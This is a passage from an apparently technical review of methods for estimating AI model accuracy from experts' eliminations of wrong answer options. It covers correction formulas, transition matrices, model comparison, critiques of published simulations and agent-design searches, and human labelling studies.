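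Each set of eliminations can be split into single eliminations so that the original formula applies. Feng and colleagues warn that splitting dilutes the information for training, and in their experiments classifiers did better when trained on whole sets. For estimating accuracy, the loss is small. When m is the same on every question, splitting gives the same estimate and slightly overstates its standard error (3.4 points instead of 3.3 for five eliminations on 300 questions). But splitting also hides which questions have only one option left, and those questions supply the lower limit that needs no assumptions.

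### Wrong eliminations

Each extra elimination also adds a chance of removing the correct option. If 3% of eliminations are wrong and there are five per question, 15% of the candidate sets lack the correct answer. Yin and colleagues mention noisy eliminations only as a possible extension, but the correction can be derived by counting hits.

Suppose a share e of the eliminations strike out the correct option, equally often whether the model is right or wrong, and the rest fall uniformly on the wrong options. Some hits now land on right answers:

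h = A × e + (1 − A)(1 − e)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives

A = [(1 − e) − (K − 1)h] / (1 − Ke)

With m eliminations per question, the same formula applies with h/m in place of h.

Take 1,000 four-option questions, a model that gets 900 of them right, and e = 3%. Wrong eliminations produce 27 hits on the 900 right answers, and correct eliminations produce about 32 hits on the 100 wrong ones. The uncorrected formula treats all 59 hits as evidence of errors and multiplies them by three, so the model appears to have an accuracy of about 82%. In general, the uncorrected estimate is too low by e(KA − 1). The error grows with the number of options and with the model's accuracy:

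| Share of eliminations that are wrong | 90% model with 4 options appears as | 90% model with 10 options appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 87% | 82% |
| 3% | 82% | 66% |
| 5% | 77% | 50% |

Small error rates therefore matter a lot for strong models, and the paid annotators in some human studies have erred more often than this. The correction also enlarges the random error, because it divides by 1 − Ke. For the 90% model on 300 four-option questions, the standard error is 4.6 points, compared with 3.1 if no eliminations were wrong. When e reaches 1/K, the eliminations are no better than random, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

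The correction can overshoot if experts and models struggle with the same questions. In an extreme case, every wrong elimination falls on a question that the model also got wrong by choosing some other option. The 90% model would then have few hits, and the corrected estimate would be 102%. An evaluator who can't rule this out can fall back on a simpler limit. At most a share e of the questions can have a hit caused by a wrong elimination, so with one elimination per question

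A ≤ 1 − h + e

For a hit rate of 5.9% and an e of 3%, accuracy is at most about 97%, whichever questions the experts got wrong.

#### How to learn the error rate

The evaluator can measure e by giving the experts questions with known answers, but the measurement has to be precise because, in the four-option example, each extra percentage point in e raises the corrected accuracy by about three points. If experts make 3 wrong eliminations on 100 test questions, the exact 95% interval for e runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. An uncorrected accuracy of 82% could then mean a corrected accuracy anywhere from 84% to 100%. With 30 wrong eliminations on 1,000 questions, the range narrows to 87% to 94%. These ranges ignore sampling error in the hit rate. They also assume that experts err as often on questions with known answers as on the real ones, which are likely to be harder.

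Without known answers, the error rate of eliminations usually can't be estimated from the eliminations alone. For yes-or-no labels, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that one annotator's data can fit many combinations of error rates and true answers. Adding a second annotator generally doesn't fix this. Under the specialist protocol, the number of "yes" answers gives a rough idea of e. In the earlier example, the specialists said "yes" to 70 of 400 queries instead of the expected 100. If they never confirm a wrong option, they must have rejected about 30 correct ones, so about 30 of their 330 "no" answers are wrong and e is about 9%. But the same count is also consistent with their confirming 5% of the wrong options. In that case, 15 of the 70 "yes" answers are false, the specialists rejected 45 correct options, and e is nearly 14%.

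Another approach is to give several experts the same query and infer their error rates from how often they disagree. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces this to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979 and explains that the usual way to get a single answer requires the experts to err independently. Without independence, the answer can only be narrowed to a range. The paper recommends measuring experts against outside evidence, then using the lower confidence limits on their reliability to calculate the final result. An evaluator who does this with e reports a range of accuracies, like the 87% to 94% above, rather than a single corrected figure.

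### The transition matrix

Experts may favour certain eliminations because of what they know. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, give the example of an annotator who is shown a meerkat and knows monkeys better than prairie dogs. This person is more likely to say "not a monkey". Yu and colleagues describe such habits with a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each elimination for each correct answer. An invented one for three diagnoses might look like this:

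| Correct diagnosis | Experts eliminate heart | Experts eliminate kidney | Experts eliminate liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Kidney | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Liver | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros on the diagonal mean that experts never strike out the correct option. Under uniform elimination, every off-diagonal entry would be 1/(K − 1), which is 0.5 here.

Suppose the model answered "liver" for 100 patients, and the experts eliminated heart for 62 of them, kidney for 32 and liver for 6. The uniform formula doubles the 6 hits and puts the model's accuracy on these patients at 88%. With the matrix, the evaluator can instead ask which mix of correct diagnoses would produce the observed eliminations. If a, b and c are the numbers of patients with heart, kidney and liver disease, then

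0.6b + 0.7c = 62

0.8a + 0.3c = 32

0.2a + 0.4b = 6

The only solution is a = 10, b = 10 and c = 80, so the model was right for 80% of these patients. Repeating this for each of the model's answers and adding up gives its overall accuracy.

The equations have a single solution only if the matrix is invertible, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose we add a fourth diagnosis, thyroid disease, and experts eliminate liver or thyroid disease, each half the time, whether the patient has heart or kidney disease. The heart and kidney rows are then identical, so we can't distinguish the two groups however many eliminations we collect. Yu and colleagues found that a classifier can sometimes still learn well from a matrix that isn't invertible, but a classifier can also use the features of each example.

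The method also assumes that the expert's eliminations depend only on the correct answer, not on the details of the case or the model's choice. It further assumes that the options mean the same thing on every question, as in a fixed list of diseases. Ordinary exams don't meet this second assumption, because "option C" means something different on each question.

To estimate the matrix, an evaluator needs some cases whose answers are certain. Yu and colleagues use about ten clear examples per category, and *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later methods often use only two to five. These small numbers are enough in training because a network first learns from the whole dataset to predict which category annotators will eliminate, and its predictions on the clear examples then fill in the matrix's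 rows. An evaluator who simply counted eliminations would need far more. With ten examples, the estimate of a probability of 0.2 would have a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points. Clear cases may also be unrepresentative, since experts might eliminate different options when the diagnosis is obvious.

The matrix can also include wrong eliminations, as non-zero diagonal entries. *CAVA* (2026), a method for judging how useful each training label is, calls them "diagonal noise" and relies on a small set of ordinary labels. The formula above for wrong eliminations is the case where every diagonal entry is e and all the other entries are equal.

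Uneven elimination is a problem when the evaluator doesn't know its pattern, but a known pattern can be more informative than uniform choice. If experts always ruled out kidney disease when the answer was heart disease, liver disease when it was kidney disease, and heart disease when it was liver disease, each elimination would reveal the correct diagnosis. Mai and colleagues use a milder version in training. They group similar images, then have an AI annotator choose its eliminations from the same four categories for every image in a group. On a dataset with 100 categories, classifier accuracy was 46% with this method, compared with 6% with uniform eliminations. They did not test it for evaluation, but the same reasoning applies. If a design guaranteed that experts eliminated half of the model's wrong answers instead of a third, the standard error of the accuracy estimate for a model with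 80% accuracy on 300 questions would fall from 4.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

### Experts who can reject but never confirm

The point estimate is unreliable if specialists can only answer "no" or "I can't rule it out" and they give the second answer for hard wrong options as well as correct ones. The evaluator can still get an upper limit on accuracy by counting hits as a share of all queries, including those that ended in "I can't rule it out".

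A random query lands on the model's own choice with probability 1/K. If specialists never reject a correct option, they can reject that choice only when the model is wrong. The share g of all queries in which a specialist rejected the model's own choice is therefore at most (1 − A)/K, which gives

A ≤ 1 − Kg

If a model has 80% accuracy on questions with four options, about 20 of 400 random queries will land on a wrong answer that the model chose. If the specialists reject all 20, g is 5% and the limit is 80%, which equals the model's accuracy. If they can reject only 15, g is 3.75% and the limit rises to 85%. If they reject none, the limit is 100%. The limit is always valid on average, and it gets closer to the model's true accuracy as the specialists get better at refuting wrong answers. There is no matching lower limit, because an answer that nobody could reject may still be wrong.

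The formula multiplies g by K, so it also multiplies the sampling error in g. With 15 hits in 400 queries, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that accuracy is at most about 91%. Checking the model's own answers directly avoids this multiplication. If the specialists reject 60 of 400 answers, the limit is again 85%, but the 95% confidence limit falls to about 88%.

If specialists wrongly reject a share b of the correct options they are asked about, the limit rises from 1 − Kg to (1 − Kg)/(1 − b). With b = 3%, the 85% limit in the example becomes 87.6%. The new limit assumes that b is no higher on the questions the model got right than on the rest.

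### Comparing two models

An evaluator choosing between two models can often do so even when the accuracy of each is very uncertain. Suppose a second model answers the same 300 questions as the model in the first table of this section, and the experts' candidate sets show the following:

| Situation | Questions | First model's lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models gave the same answer | 240 | 0 |
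| Only the first model's answer is left | 35 | +35 |
| The first model's answer is out, the second's is still possible | 10 | −10 to 0 |
| The answers differ and both are still possible | 15 | −15 to +15 |
| Total | 300 | +10 to +50 |

If the experts also left 150 of the 240 shared answers open and confirmed 60, the first model's accuracy is between 31.7% and 86.7% and the second's is between 20% and 78.3%. Although these ranges overlap heavily, the first model is certainly better on these questions, by between 3.3 and 16.7 percentage points, because a shared answer, right or wrong, affects both models' accuracy equally.

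Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, uses this principle to decide when an evaluator can stop collecting labels. The method checks whether one model would win under every possible set of answers to the unlabelled examples. It computes the difference between the models directly, because comparing a separate range for each model can pair a best case for one with a worst case for the other that could never occur together. Kuboyama notes that examples on which all the models agree can't change a ranking by plain accuracy. They can matter for scores that take confidence into account, because those scores penalize a shared mistake more for a model that was more confident in it.

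Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, measured how much the joint calculation helps. They studied the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Even when every example on which two models disagreed was labeled, the labels of the examples on which they agreed could change which model had the higher F1. Computing the difference jointly was enough to choose a model within 0.01 of the better score in about 79% of comparisons, compared with 7% when computing a separate range for each model.

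In these studies, each label is either known or missing, whereas a candidate set gives partial information about the label. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also finds errors without an answer key, by looking for contradictions. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share at least one error. Like eliminations, contradictions give only a minimum number of errors, because this method misses shared errors that cause no contradiction.

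The guarantees all require correct labels, and a few wrong ones can erase a narrow lead. In the table, the first model's minimum lead of 10 questions depends on the 35 where only its answer is left. If the second model's answer to one of these was correct and the experts struck it out by mistake, the lead would shrink by two, so five such mistakes would erase it.

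## Simulations: invented eliminations on benchmarks with known answers

Yin and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks with answer keys. For each question, a computer used the key to pick a wrong option at random, which took the place of an expert's elimination. The researchers also used the keys to calculate the model's accuracy on the full benchmark, so they could check how close each estimate came to it.

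### Four benchmarks

MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and the researchers kept the 9,795 questions that have ten options. MedQA has four-option questions from US medical licensing exams, and GPQA has four-option, graduate-level science questions. The researchers also turned the MATH competition problems into 11,751 five-option questions. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, answered the first three sets. In a pilot on MATH, it scored close to 100% and had trouble with the answer format, so the researchers used GPT-4.1-nano there instead, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt to reason step by step.

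Each run used 300 ordinary labels and 300 eliminations, or 120 of each on the much smaller GPQA. The researchers did three runs per benchmark with different random seeds. The table gives the average estimates in percent, with the average within-run standard deviation in brackets.

| Benchmark (options) | Accuracy on all questions | Ordinary labels | Same number of eliminations | Inverse-variance mix |
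|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA (4) | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA (4) | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH, plain prompt (5) | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) |
| MATH, step by step (5) | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 83.9 (1.6) |
| Average deviation from full set | – | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.42 |

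The three estimates behind the excellent-looking MMLU-Pro average of 77.0% vary widely. With 300 eliminations and ten options, each hit lowers the estimate by three percentage points. Only one set of hit counts fits the average and spread that Yin and colleagues report: 11, 9 and 3. The three estimates are therefore 67%, 73% and 91%, and an evaluator would normally have only one of them.

Three runs are also too few to check that the estimate is unbiased. The average of three MMLU-Pro runs has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a bias of several points could easily go unnoticed. The within-run standard deviations don't independently test the theory, because the researchers calculated them from the variance formula. The spread between runs does test it, but three runs are too few to measure that spread well. On MMLU-Pro, the spread was 12.5 points, compared with the formula's 8.0, a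 difference that chance could easily explain.

A stronger test would have needed almost no extra compute. Once a model has answered every question, a computer can redraw the questions and eliminations any number of times. A thousand redraws would give the average MMLU-Pro estimate to within about half a point. The formula has a proof, so the result is hardly in doubt, but the published runs add less support than the close averages suggest.

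### The mix of both kinds of label

Yin and colleagues conclude that mixing ordinary labels and eliminations gives the best balance of bias and variance. The average deviation was 1.42 points for the mix and 1.92 for ordinary labels alone, but the whole difference comes from MATH with the plain prompt, where the mix was 0.7 points off and ordinary labels were 3.4 points off. Without that row, ordinary labels would be very slightly ahead. Eliminations alone also had a smaller average deviation than ordinary labels, even though their standard errors are two to three times as large. An average over five rows of three runs therefore can't rank the methods.

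The mix has the smallest within-run standard deviation in every row, which is a better reason to prefer it, but it also uses far more labels. To match what the specialist protocol would produce, the researchers added K − 1 eliminations for every ordinary label, so the MMLU-Pro mix had 300 ordinary labels and 2,700 eliminations. Getting these from specialists would take about 3,000 queries. If the evaluator used those queries to check the model's own answers directly, the standard error would be about 0.8 points instead of 1.8.

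The researchers also tried eliminations alone, in samples large enough to match the precision of the ordinary labels. By their formula, this takes about 3,400 eliminations on MMLU-Pro. These estimates were the least accurate, differing from the full-set accuracy by 2.8 points on average. Four were two to three points too low, and the fifth, on GPQA, was four points too high. If the three runs on each benchmark were independent, errors this large overall would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Because the errors went in both directions, a simple bias in the formula is a less likely explanation. The runs may have shared questions or eliminations, in which case averaging three of them would remove less noise than averaging three independent runs.

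Another experiment, which the conference slides of Yin and colleagues present as the main one, compared ways of weighting the two kinds of label. Yin and colleagues kept 300 ordinary labels from MedQA and raised the number of eliminations from 300 to 6,000. With 900 eliminations, giving both estimates equal weight is close to the best choice. With 6,000, the best weight on the ordinary labels falls to about 14%, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for equal weights. The best weight always does at least as well as equal weights, because by definition it minimises the variance. The experiment shows the size of the gain, which is small unless one kind of label is far more plentiful than at the formula's balance point.

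### Finance reports and medical abstracts

Two further tests come closer to the setting that motivated the method, in which each answer option falls within one specialist's field. EDINET-Bench contains Japanese companies' financial reports, and the model has to pick the company's industry from a list of 16. An analyst who covers banks could in principle tell from a report that the company isn't a bank. The Medical Abstracts dataset sorts summaries of research papers into five categories of disease. Yin and colleagues chose it because they knew of no public medical benchmark whose categories each match a medical specialty.

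| | Finance, 496 reports | Finance, 3,269 reports | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 19.4 (7.1) | 21.7 (2.9) | 70.4 (1.0) |
| Eliminations | 10.8 (16.5) | 26.6 (5.9) | 68.8 (1.1) |
| Inverse-variance mix | 18.0 (6.5) | 22.6 (2.6) | 69.7 (0.7) |

The eliminations helped very little on the smaller finance set. The reported figures imply that the three runs gave accuracy estimates of about 3%, 10% and 19%, the first of which is below the 6% expected from random guessing. The variance formula predicts such poor estimates. With 16 options and an accuracy of about 20%, it takes more than 70 eliminations to match one ordinary label, and there were only 15 for each ordinary label. Adding the eliminations to the ordinary labels reduced the standard deviation from 7.1 to 6.5 points, about as much as adding six more ordinary labels would.

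The larger finance set gave steadier results, but estimates from eliminations were still only half as precise as estimates from one-fifteenth as many ordinary labels. On the medical abstracts, the two were almost equally precise. That test had fewer answer options, a more accurate model and, judging from the standard deviations, roughly 9,000 eliminations.

Yin and colleagues give no full-set accuracy for these tests, so their results show how much the estimates vary but not how close they are to the true accuracy. In both the larger finance set and the medical abstracts, some categories are much more common than others. This doesn't harm the estimate, because the eliminations are still uniform within each question.

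### Several eliminations from one question

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers converted each labelled item into K − 1 eliminations, one for every wrong option, and then discarded the ordinary label. If this is meant literally, the eliminations for each question together identify its correct answer, so the "elimination" estimate would equal the accuracy computed from the answer key.

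The variance formula treats each elimination as coming from a different question, so it would then slightly overstate the standard error, which is harmless. But if these eliminations were mixed with ordinary labels for the same questions, the formula would understate the standard error. For a model with 80% accuracy on 300 four-option questions, it would give 1.7 points for the mix, while the true standard error would still be 2.3 because the eliminations add no information.

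The finance results indicate that Yin and colleagues avoided this. Their standard deviations fit 31 ordinary labels and 465 eliminations, which add up to the 496 reports in the dataset. So each report seems to have received one label, as the formulas require, with one report in 16 getting an ordinary label. If the eliminations had come from the same 31 reports, the two estimates would have been identical, but they were 10.8% and 19.4%. Anyone reusing the method should collect one label per report rather than follow the appendix's wording.

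### Eliminations as a score for designing agents

Yin and colleagues also used eliminations to improve agentic systems. An agentic system here is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, for instance to draft an answer, review it and take a vote among several drafts. Researchers have built programs that automatically search for good designs for these systems. The search program must score each candidate design, normally by its accuracy on questions with an answer key.

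The researchers modified two existing search programs, ADAS and AFlow, to replace this score with one based on eliminations. The programs scored candidates on 88 validation questions from GPQA, or 120 from MATH or the medical abstracts. The researchers then measured the chosen systems' accuracy on separate test questions, 458 for GPQA and 800 for each of the others. They report that these systems beat seven designs made by hand, such as having several copies of a model debate each other.

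They tried two versions of the score. The raw version is q, the share of answers that survive elimination. The transformed version is the accuracy estimate, (K − 1)q − (K − 2). Test accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Benchmark | Search | Raw score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | ADAS | 47.2 | 42.4 |
| GPQA | AFlow | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | ADAS | 88.1 | 84.2 |
| MATH | AFlow | 86.5 | 86.8 |
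| Medical abstracts | ADAS | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| Medical abstracts | AFlow | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to "variance amplification". The transformation multiplies the variance of the score by (K − 1)². They argue that this makes noise worse when the signal is weak, as on GPQA, and matters less when the signal is strong.

This explanation doesn't work as it stands. The transformation multiplies both the noise and the real differences between candidates by K − 1, so whichever candidate has the highest raw score also has the highest transformed score. On 88 GPQA questions, the standard error for a system with 45% accuracy is about 12 points for the transformed score and about 4 for the raw score, but a real gap between two candidates is also a third as large in the raw score. The explanation also fits the results badly. The systems scored highest on MATH, where the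 signal should be strongest, yet ADAS did almost four points worse there with the transformed score.

#### How each search uses the score

Rescaling can still affect a search that uses the size of the scores and not only their order. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes ADAS, in which a language model called the meta agent writes the code for each new system. The meta agent's prompt contains an archive of earlier systems and their scores. It might respond differently to a score of 85% than to one of 55%, perhaps by making smaller changes, but nobody has shown that this happens here.

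Some evidence suggests that the meta agent makes little use of the archive. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) repeated this kind of search on several benchmarks, including GPQA. The search did better when the prompt contained only the seven initial systems and their scores than when it contained the whole growing archive. With the shorter prompt, the scores of new systems are used only to pick the winner at the end, and rescaling them does not change which system wins.

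AFlow uses the size of the scores directly. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, have the program choose which earlier design to modify next at random, with a probability that depends on its score s:

probability = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(s − s_max)) / (sum of the same exponential over all n candidates)

Here s_max is the best score so far. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and α sets how strongly the program favours high scores. In the main text, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4.

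Suppose two designs have survival rates of 85% and 80% on four-option questions. Their transformed scores are 55% and 40%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 15. If AFlow works in percentage points, the chance that it builds on the better-scoring design rises from 80% to 90%. If it works in fractions, the chance rises only from 50.4% to 51.2%. The transformed score can therefore make AFlow build more often on designs that score well, including those that were merely lucky on a small validation set. This is the most charitable reading of variance amplification. But the two scores gave nearly the same results in AFlow. The large differences were all in ADAS, which has no such formula.

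#### Chance and the choice of variant

Random variation is a simpler explanation. Both searches rely on a language model that proposes different designs each time, so two searches with the same score would also produce different systems. Yin and colleagues report one result for each combination of benchmark, search and score. The test questions also add noise. On GPQA, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 3.3 points if we treat their results as independent, so a gap of 4.8 points is unremarkable. The gap of 6.2 points on the medical abstracts is too large for test noise alone to explain, so those two systems probably differ in quality. Someone would have to repeat each search several times to learn whether the score caused the difference.

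*ADIAS* (2026), a later paper on automated agent design, gives 95% confidence intervals for the difference between its method and the strongest competitor on the same test tasks. Such intervals would have helped here, though they reflect only the uncertainty from sampling test tasks, not the variation between searches.

The comparison with hand-made designs has a related weakness. For each search, the researchers ran both versions of the score and reported the one that performed better. If they judged this by test accuracy, the reported figure is biased upwards. Even if the two systems were equally good, picking the better of two GPQA results would add about 1.3 points on average, and variation between searches would add more. An evaluator without an answer key couldn't choose this way. For ADAS on the medical abstracts, the choice changes the result from 61.6% to 67.8%.

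It is also unclear how much the eliminations contributed. The paper describes no search guided by ordinary labels, which would show how much worse the search does with the weaker signal, and none guided by random scores, which would show how well it does with no signal. Hu and colleagues start ADAS with hand-made designs in its archive, so a search that only recombined them might do fairly well. In AFlow, the model that writes new designs normally receives logs containing the expected answers. Yin and colleagues list changes only to AFlow's prompt and to how the program extracts answers. If they left the logs unchanged, that search had access to correct answers as well as eliminations.

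Yin and colleagues also examined the best systems for the medical abstracts. The ADAS system first lists the medical principles in an abstract and then classifies it. The AFlow system writes a review, generates several answers and combines them. Yin and colleagues take these structures as a sign that eliminations shaped how the systems reason, but the searches could have arrived at these designs with almost any score. One of the hand-made designs that ADAS starts with already tells the model to consider the underlying principles first. Zhang and colleagues supply AFlow with ready-made components for reviewing and for combining answers, and their prompt recommends both.

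### What random eliminations leave out

No replication or extension of these experiments appears to have been published as of December 2026. Yin and colleagues have released their code, but they warn that results may change as OpenAI updates or retires the models. This hardly matters for the accuracy estimates, because when a computer draws eliminations uniformly, the result depends only on the model's accuracy, the number of options and the sample size. A much stronger model would give the same kind of results at a higher accuracy.

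Simulated eliminations help with planning by showing, for example, that an evaluator with a few hundred eliminations on ten-option questions should expect errors of eight points or more, and that evaluating a weak model on a 16-option task takes thousands. They cannot test the assumptions about experts, because the computer generates them from the answer key in a way that satisfies those assumptions. The simulation never eliminates a correct option, avoids a tempting wrong one, or leaves a question unanswered. The finance simulation uses real reports but no real analysts. A real bank analyst might hesitate over a retailer that earns much of its profit from credit cards, and the model might find the same company confusing.

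A simulation could include such failings, for instance by striking out the correct option in 3% of eliminations. But the programmer would have to guess the rate and pattern of these mistakes, which can only be learned from data on real specialists.

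## Human studies: how people eliminate options

Researchers have measured how often paid online workers rule out the correct category for a photograph, and how often students rule out the correct answer in an exam. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count these errors. None of the workers or students were specialists working at the limits of their field, but their error rates are the best starting point so far.

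### Online workers who rule out one category

For *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected eliminations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photograph and four category names, such as "airplane" or "cat", and picked one that did not apply. The four names were drawn at random from a list of 10 or 20. Three workers labelled each photograph, and each worker saw a new draw of names. Workers earned three cents for every ten photographs. The photographs came from standard collections that already had nearly error-free labels.

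| Dataset | Categories (K) | Wrong eliminations | Wrong when the correct name was on offer | 90% model would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 10 | 3.93% | 9.8% | 59% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 20 | 2.80% | 14.0% | 42% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 10 | 5.19% | 13.0% | 48% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 20 | 3.21% | 16.1% | 35% |

The third column gives the published wrong-elimination rates. They look low partly because the workers often had no chance to make a mistake. With ten categories, four random names include the correct one only 40% of the time, and on the other 60% of queries any choice is a correct elimination. Dividing 3.93% by 40% gives an error rate of 9.8% on the queries where a mistake was possible, compared with 25% for random guessing.

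The values in the last column are calculated rather than measured in an experiment. They come from applying the earlier formula for wrong eliminations to each published rate, with the same assumptions. For CLCIFAR10, a model with 90% accuracy would appear to have about 59%, because the uncorrected estimate is too low by 0.0393 × (10 × 0.9 − 1), or about 31 points.

An ordinary exam question always shows the correct option, so the 9.8% error rate is more relevant to a four-option test. At that rate, a model that is 90% accurate would appear to be about 64% accurate. Even this may be optimistic, because the wrong names in CLImage were random, while exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible.

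People struck out the correct category surprisingly often, given that most of the photographs showed everyday things like cats and trucks. Some of the images are hard to make out because the CIFAR originals are tiny and the researchers had to enlarge them. Some workers may also have misread the task and picked the category that *did* apply, which would eliminate the correct answer every time. Wang, Mai and colleagues did not separate these causes. The distinction matters here because a cardiologist on an evaluation panel is unlikely to misread the instructions but may well misjudge a difficult case.

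The workers' eliminations were wrong less often than ordinary labels for similar images, but they improved less on blind guessing. About 4% of the eliminations in CLCIFAR10 were wrong, which is 61% below the 10% expected from guessing. When other workers named the category of CIFAR-10 images directly, about 18% of their labels were wrong, which is 80% below the 90% expected from guessing. People made fewer mistakes when eliminating mainly because even a random elimination is usually correct.

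### Which options people choose to strike out

The workers' choices were far from uniform. They picked options that were obviously wrong or that they knew well. On CLCIFAR10 they favoured "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but when the photograph showed a vehicle, they chose animals such as "bird" and "cat" more often. On the ImageNet-based sets they preferred names that are easy to picture, such as "pizza", "torch", "iPod" and "tractor", and tended to avoid "cardigan", "alp", "bannister" and "gazelle".

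This habit probably makes an accuracy estimate too high. A model that misidentifies a cat is more likely to call it a dog than an airplane, so eliminating "airplane" rarely catches the model's mistakes. Eliminating the correct answer by mistake pushes the estimate down, but an evaluator can't count on the two errors cancelling out because their sizes depend on the model's accuracy.

Suppose that 3.93% of eliminations are wrong, as on CLCIFAR10, and assume for illustration that the correct ones fall on the model's wrong answers half as often as uniform choices would. The uncorrected formula would then give about 63% for a model with 90% accuracy and 58% for a model with 50%. The 40-point difference would shrink to 5 points, and an evaluator might well conclude that the models were about equally good.

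Wang, Mai and colleagues trained classifiers on the human eliminations to find out which flaw does more harm in training. The best classifier reached 38% accuracy on CLCIFAR10, compared with 64% after training on computer-generated eliminations that were uniform and always correct, and 83% with ordinary labels. Removing the wrong eliminations closed most of the gap with the computer-generated ones. The uneven choices barely changed the best accuracy, but they made some methods more likely to overfit, or learn quirks of the training data.

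Despite that finding, uneven choices still matter when estimating accuracy. A classifier in training can combine eliminations from thousands of similar photographs, so it can learn from "not an airplane" even if "not a dog" is rare. The accuracy formula can't make up for the missing eliminations of "dog".

The transition matrix is based on the assumption that people's eliminations depend only on the correct answer. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the human eliminations with random draws from the measured matrix, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by less than four points. For photographs in fixed categories, the matrix therefore seems to capture most of what matters for training.

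The wrong eliminations were harder to imitate. The researchers built a synthetic dataset meant to match the human error rate, but with randomly spread errors. Five training methods designed to tolerate wrong eliminations did 12 to 23 points better on it than on the human data. Wang, Mai and colleagues conclude that human mistakes differ in some basic way from random ones. If so, a correction that assumes evenly spread mistakes may also fail on human eliminations, even if the evaluator knows the overall error rate exactly.

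Another approach is to find the individual mistakes. *CAVA* compares each photograph with 2,000 images of known category. If a photograph labelled "not a cat" closely resembles the known cats, the elimination is probably wrong. The method ranks a wrong elimination as more suspicious than a correct one over 95% of the time. However, it needs a classifier that can already recognise the correct answer most of the time, so an evaluator whose questions no expert can answer has no comparable method.

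### Choosing a classifier by eliminations alone

An evaluator may only need to know which of several models is best. Wang, Mai and colleagues tested whether eliminations can guide that choice. They trained classifiers with each of ten methods at several learning rates (training step sizes), then picked a rate by scoring the classifiers from eliminations on held-out images. They tried two scores, including the unbiased accuracy estimate. For comparison, they picked a rate using the same number of ordinary labels. They then measured each chosen classifier's accuracy on test images.

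Choosing a classifier by eliminations usually gave a worse one. Even the better of the two scores lowered test accuracy by up to about 5 points. In one case, the unbiased estimate alone led to a classifier with 12.6% accuracy instead of 23.2%.

Sampling noise is a more likely cause of the loss than human error. Human error can't be the main reason, because the loss was sometimes greater with computer-generated eliminations that were uniform and never wrong. The loss with those eliminations reached 12 points, although the classifiers were also more accurate, so their accuracy had further to fall. With ten categories and 5,000 held-out images, the accuracy estimate for a 60% classifier has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary labels. The smaller ImageNet-based set had only about 500 held-out images, so the standard error is above 10 points. With this much noise, the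 classifier with the highest score will often be one whose score was high by chance.

These results concern ranking, and Wang, Mai and colleagues did not report how close the estimates were to each classifier's true accuracy. Judging by the table above, the estimates would probably have been far too low for a strong model.

### Ten workers per image

Wang, Wu and colleagues got much better results from candidate sets. For their dataset, PLCIFAR10, they showed each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to ten workers, who marked every category that might apply. Leaving a category unmarked amounts to eliminating it. Most workers expressed little doubt, since they marked only 1.4 categories per image on average.

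The researchers made two versions of the dataset. One pools the marks of all ten workers, so a category is eliminated only if nobody marked it. The other keeps the largest set that any single worker gave for the image.

| Version | Average candidates left (of 10) | Sets without the correct category | Wrong eliminations, as a share of all eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers pooled | 4.87 | 0.13% | 0.03% |
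| Largest single set | 3.49 | 17.56% | 2.7% |

The last column was calculated here from the other two. Individual workers made errors about as often as those in CLImage. Pooling their answers removed nearly all of these errors, but the pooled sets still lacked the correct category for about 65 images. If ten workers each missed the correct category a fifth of the time, independently of one another, they would almost never all miss it on the same image, so some photographs must have misled nearly everyone.

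An upper bound on a model's accuracy can be too low if it relies on correct eliminations. The candidate sets omitted the correct answer for 17.56% of the images, so an evaluator would conclude that a perfect model's accuracy was at most 82.4%. With the pooled sets, the limit would be 99.87%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues then used the covering rate, the share of answers that lie in the candidate set, to choose among trained classifiers. They tested 26 training methods with a standard image network, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each. Choosing by covering rate came close to choosing by true labels. On the pooled sets, the classifier chosen by covering rate was on average 0.9 points less accurate than the one chosen by true labels, and 2.6 points less accurate at worst. On the largest single sets, the average loss was 1.6 points and the worst was 5.1.

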